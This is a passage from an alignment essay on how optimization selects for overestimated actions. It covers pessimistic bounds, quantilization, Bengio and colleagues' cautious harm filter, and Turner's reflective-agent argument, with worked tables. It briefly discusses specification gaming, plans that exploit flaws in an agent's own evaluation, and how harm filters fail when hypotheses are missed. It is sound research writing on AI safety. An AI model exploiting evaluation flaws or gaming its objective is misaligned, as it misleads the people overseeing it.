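If the agent knows a limit b(a) on the size of its inference error for each action, it can choose the action with the highest V̂(a) − b(a), which is the lowest exact value compatible with the estimate. This rule is common in offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns from a fixed set of old data.

If â is the action chosen this way, the regret is at most 2b(a*):

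1. V(â) ≥ V̂(â) − b(â), because the agent overestimates â by at most b(â).
2. V̂(â) − b(â) ≥ V̂(a*) − b(a*), because â has the highest score.
3. V̂(a*) − b(a*) ≥ V(a*) − 2b(a*), because the agent underestimates a* by at most b(a*).

The result depends only on b(a*), the error limit for the best action. Estimates for other actions can be very inaccurate, as long as their error limits are large enough to cover the errors. In contrast, an agent that takes the action â with the highest estimate V̂ can have a regret of up to b(â) + b(a*), and its search tends to choose an action whose estimate has a large error.

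The same argument works for any other action a in place of a*, so the agent always gets at least V(a) − 2b(a). It therefore does nearly as well as the best action it can evaluate accurately, even if the best action overall is a strange plan that it can't evaluate well.

The village planner can get b(a) from Hoeffding's inequality. This makes b(a) proportional to the range of the action's utilities, which is 50 for felling, 2 for thinning and 10 for leaving the wood alone. The table uses the unlucky sample of ten hypotheses that contained no sacred grove. Its limits hold for all three actions with 99% probability.

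| Action | Estimate | b(a) | Estimate − b(a) | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fell | 7.6 | 28.3 | −20.7 | 2.6 |
| Thin | 5.7 | 1.1 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| Leave | 1.8 | 5.7 | −3.9 | 2.8 |

The pessimistic planner thins the wood, and would do so with almost any ten hypotheses. A planner who chooses the action with the highest average fells it 32% of the time. They differ because the pessimistic planner knows that felling can go very badly under some hypothesis, even one that the sample missed. If b were the same for every action, subtracting it would not change the ranking.

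The drawback is that the agent passes over good actions that are hard to evaluate. For example, it chooses thinning over a plan worth 9 that has an estimate of 9 and a limit of 10. The agent can recover some of this value by using more computing time on actions with a high estimate and a large b(a). However, a pessimistic rule didn't help in Oren and colleagues' grid worlds.

The proof also fails if b(a) is too small for even one action the search could pick, because step 1 has to hold for whichever action it picks. Suppose b(a) is 0.5 for each of a million actions, and is large enough for all but one, a worthless action that the agent overestimates by 100. That action scores 99.5, and the search picks it. In general, if the overestimation exceeds b(a) by at most s for every action, the regret can be as large as 2b(a*) + s. A pessimistic search still favors actions with a large e(a) − b(a),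 though not those with a large e(a) alone.

The agent's choice therefore depends on how it computes b. In the earlier example, the risky action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing a million, and the safe action is worth 0.9. If 1,000 draws all miss the bad hypothesis and the agent computes b from the spread of its sample, b is zero and the agent takes the risky action. If it instead uses the full range of utilities, b is about 55,000 and the agent takes the safe action. However, it would then also reject a plan with a one in a trillion chance of losing a million, unless it took about 300 trillion draws.

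### Quantilization

Quantilization is a rule that needs no error limit for individual actions. Jessica Taylor proposed it while she was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment nonprofit, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes it. The agent starts with a base distribution γ over actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely a person is to take them. It sorts these actions by estimated value, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of them at random in proportion to γ. With q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q shrinks towards zero it approaches ordinary maximization.

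An action can become at most 1/q times as likely as it was under the base. Let ε be the average overestimation under the base, counting underestimates as zero, and let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer picks a. Then

average overestimation ≤ Σ Q(a)·max(e(a), 0) ≤ Σ [γ(a)/q]·max(e(a), 0) = ε/q.

With ε = 0.001, the limits are:

| Fraction kept, q | Limit on average overestimation |
|---|---|
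| 1 (imitation) | 0.001 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

If utilities lie between 0 and 1, the last two rows offer no protection, since no estimate within that range can be too high by more than 1. The limit can also be reached. If one base action in 1,000 is worthless but has an estimate of 1, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 may pick only such actions.

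We can see how much value the agent gives up by returning to the search over a million actions, where the exact values are standard normal and the errors have standard deviation 0.5. We assume every action is equally likely under the base distribution.

| Rule | Average exact value, normal errors | Average exact value, heavy-tailed errors (Student t) |
|---|---|---|
| Random action | 0 | 0 |
| Top 10% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
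| Top 1% | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Highest estimate | 4.35 | 0.1 |

An agent that picks from the top 1% of actions loses almost half of what it could have had if the errors are normally distributed, but if they are heavy-tailed, it gets about twenty times as much as it would by taking the action with the highest estimate. An agent that doesn't know how heavy the tail is could reasonably accept the possible loss for the possible gain.

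The loss can be greater when an action has many adjustable settings. *AISC team report* notes that in high dimensions, almost all actions in the top fraction have estimates near its lower cutoff. Suppose the estimate falls with the squared distance from a peak in 1,000 dimensions, and the base distribution is roughly uniform across the top fraction. The average action's shortfall from the peak is then 99.8% of the worst action's shortfall within that fraction. The team had not yet tested whether such rules do better than maximizing with approximate beliefs.

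### Why randomize?

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski gives two reasons to take quantilization seriously, without claiming that it is the final answer. One, from game theory, is that random choice is harder to exploit. If an opponent can make an action look better than it is, they can exploit an agent that always picks the action with the highest estimate. Ordinary inference errors aren't arranged by an opponent, so this reason matters mainly when another party supplies the options.

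His other reason is that greater certainty about the objective allows more optimization. Under the ε/q limit, an agent needs q to be at least 10ε to guarantee that average overestimation is at most 0.1, so halving the error lets it halve q and search twice as hard. This led Demski to suspect that no approximate account of uncertainty justifies unlimited optimization. But the ε/q limit relies only on the average error. If the error were known to be small for every action, unlimited optimization would still be safe.

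*When to use quantilization*, a forum post, explains why penalizing unusual actions doesn't give the same protection as quantilizing. An agent that maximizes its estimate minus a penalty for improbability still tends to settle on a single action, and the estimate's error may be concentrated on that action. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 × ln(1/γ(a)). A worthless action with an estimate of 1 and a base probability of one in a million scores 0.86. A good action with an estimate of 0.8 and a base probability of 1% scores 0.75. The agent takes the worthless action every time, whereas a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would pick it with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000.

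### Choosing and testing the base distribution

*Another view of quantilizers* also treats the method as a response to Goodhart's law when the objective is only estimated. Taylor was concerned about hidden costs that the utility function leaves out, which designers can't easily measure. They can measure inference error more easily, by recomputing the values of actions drawn from the base. If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and designers find no overestimation in 3,000 recomputed actions, ε is below 0.001 with 95% confidence. That is low enough to hold average overestimation to 0.1 for the top 1%. Holding it to 0.1 for the top millionth would take 30 million tests, because the number of tests has to grow in proportion to the strength of selection.

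For a trained action network, a natural base is the distribution of actions it was trained on. If s² is the average squared error over that distribution, the same argument limits average overestimation among the top fraction q of actions to s/√q. With s² = 0.0001, this limit is 0.1 for the top 1% and 10 for the top millionth. If the program samples from a learned imitation of the base, the designers should test the actions it produces, because errors in the imitation may make odd actions too likely.

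If designers know only the average signed error, it matters whether the errors are overestimates or underestimates. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, compares what each rule can guarantee. Quantilization has the best guarantee when estimates can be much too high but not much too low. When estimates are never too high by more than a fixed amount, maximizing or imitating guarantees more. When errors have no limit in either direction, only imitation guarantees anything, because large underestimates in the base can cancel out equally large overestimates in the average. The ε above avoids this problem because it counts only overestimates.

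Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the objective itself was wrong, so the results are only indirect evidence about inference error. The quantilizers learned from high-scoring human demonstrations. In all three tasks, they did better on the true goal than a reinforcement learning program that maximized the wrong objective. But they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping robot task, and they did somewhat worse than imitation in pinball, the only task where the theory gave a guarantee.

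MIRI lists repeated games as a weakness, along with cases where ordinary base actions have very high or very low expected utility. Repetition weakens the limit quickly. If each of ten decisions can make an action 100 times as likely, a sequence of ten actions can become 10²⁰ times as likely. Harm that requires a long, coordinated plan can therefore become common even though each choice stays close to the base distribution.

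### Cautious filtering

The two rules so far compare estimated values. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) instead analyze a filter that rejects an action if any plausible theory predicts harm, like the filter in Bengio's earlier proposal. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is correct. A majority vote can approve a harmful action if the correct member is in the minority. A committee that follows its most pessimistic member never underestimates the harm, but it may reject nearly every action. They therefore consider only the plausible theories.

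The filter sorts hypotheses by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a share α of the total for itself and all the more probable ones. If θ* is the true hypothesis, with prior probability P(θ*), and α < δ·P(θ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ

P(harm | a, θ*) ≤ the highest P(harm | a, θ) among the hypotheses kept,

for every action and at every point in time. The agent rejects an action if the right-hand side exceeds a threshold C.

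The proof uses the reciprocal of the posterior probability of the true hypothesis, θ*. This reciprocal starts at 1/P(θ*) and does not rise on average as data arrive, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/(δ·P(θ*)) is at most δ. If it never does, the posterior probability of θ* stays above α, and the filter keeps θ*. The proof doesn't require independent observations, so it covers an agent whose choices affect what it sees. The set of hypotheses depends only on the data, so with exact inference, searching over more actions can't weaken the guarantee.

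Bengio and colleagues tested the filter on a bandit problem with ten actions. Each action has a known list of ten yes-or-no features, and its average reward is the number of features it shares with a hidden list. An episode lasts up to 25 rounds, but a reward above a certain level makes the bandit explode, which counts as a death and ends the episode. There are only 1,024 possible hidden lists, all equally probable at the start, so a program can compute the posterior exactly by going through them all. The experiment therefore tests the filter without the errors of approximate inference.

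The results, over 10,000 episodes for each setting, depended strongly on α:

- With α close to 1, the filter rarely rejected an action. Deaths were frequent. Rewards were higher up to a point, but at the loosest threshold early deaths began to reduce them.
- With α close to 0, it rejected almost everything, so both deaths and rewards were low.
- With α in between, it performed much like a filter that uses the average harm probability under the posterior, sometimes with fewer deaths and more reward, and sometimes the reverse.

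A threshold on each action also doesn't limit deaths over a whole episode very well. If every action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, an agent has about a 93% chance of dying within 25 rounds.

The cautious filter has no clear advantage over an ordinary average when inference is exact, but it may have one when inference is slightly wrong. If an error halves the probability of a hypothesis that predicts harm, it also halves that hypothesis's effect on the average. The maximum that the filter uses doesn't change, provided the filter still keeps the hypothesis.

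The filter gives no protection against a harm if the program misses the hypothesis that predicts it, because the maximum covers only hypotheses the program has found. If the program never finds the hypothesis that the grove is sacred, none of its plausible hypotheses will predict harm from felling, and it will approve the felling. The predicted probability of harm may then be zero when the true probability is one. The theorem still holds for the exact posterior, but it doesn't apply to the program's approximation.

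Finding every hypothesis that matters takes much more work than estimating an average. If α is 1 in 10,000, at most 10,000 hypotheses can have a posterior probability that high, and about 138,000 independent draws from the exact posterior will include all of them with 99% probability. But α has to be smaller than the prior probability of the truth. If that prior is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and δ is 0.01, the filter has to consider hypotheses with posterior probabilities as low as about 10⁻³². No sampler could draw them all, and a filter that did consider them would probably reject almost any action. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their set of hypotheses is much harder to approximate than the posterior, and they list the effect of approximation errors as an open problem.

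### Would a reflective agent avoid fooling itself?

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in several essays from 2022 that the problem lies in picturing an agent as something that searches all possible plans for the highest score. His argument is about imperfect values, but it applies equally to imperfect estimates. He observes that his brother cares about him imperfectly, yet he wouldn't expect a much more intelligent version of his brother to ruin his life. If every imperfection became disastrous under enough optimization, he should expect exactly that. (Turner has since called the presentation of one of these essays somewhat confused.)

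He illustrates the alternative with two children. One wants his mother to judge that he is working hard, while the other wants to work hard. For the first child, a plan that fools his mother is as good as one that involves working, so her judgment would have to be reliable for every plan he could imagine. The second child sometimes misjudges his own plans, but he has no reason to look for ones that he would misjudge.

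Turner extends this to an agent that can think about its own thinking. If such an agent wants diamonds, it can predict that searching trillions of plans for the one with the highest estimate would probably lead it to a plan that exploits a flaw in its evaluation and produces few diamonds, so it plans another way. Turner accepts that the agent may still pick a plan because it overestimated that plan, but he expects such errors to be small among the plans it would normally consider.

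This is a good argument against deliberate self-deception, but selection on error happens without any intention, whenever a higher estimate makes an action more likely to be chosen. Smith and Winkler's analysts wanted good projects too, and the optimizer's curse still affected them.

Turner's own sketch of a planner has this property. It starts with a simple plan, generates a few changes at a time, and keeps a change if it raises the predicted number of diamonds. The earlier search that built a worthless plan out of 1,000 optional parts used nearly the same procedure. None of its steps involved looking for a flaw, and each part's error was small.

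Considering fewer plans helps, because the largest error among ten plans is usually much smaller than the largest among a million. But if designers trained the network that proposes plans by rewarding it for high estimates, it may have learned over millions of attempts what makes a plan look better than it is. The agent can then choose an overestimated plan even if it considers only three.

A reflective agent can also use what it knows about its errors to narrow its search, increase b(a) for strange plans or sample from a trusted base. But it first has to predict where its estimates will go wrong, and it can't do that using the same approximation that missed a decisive hypothesis.
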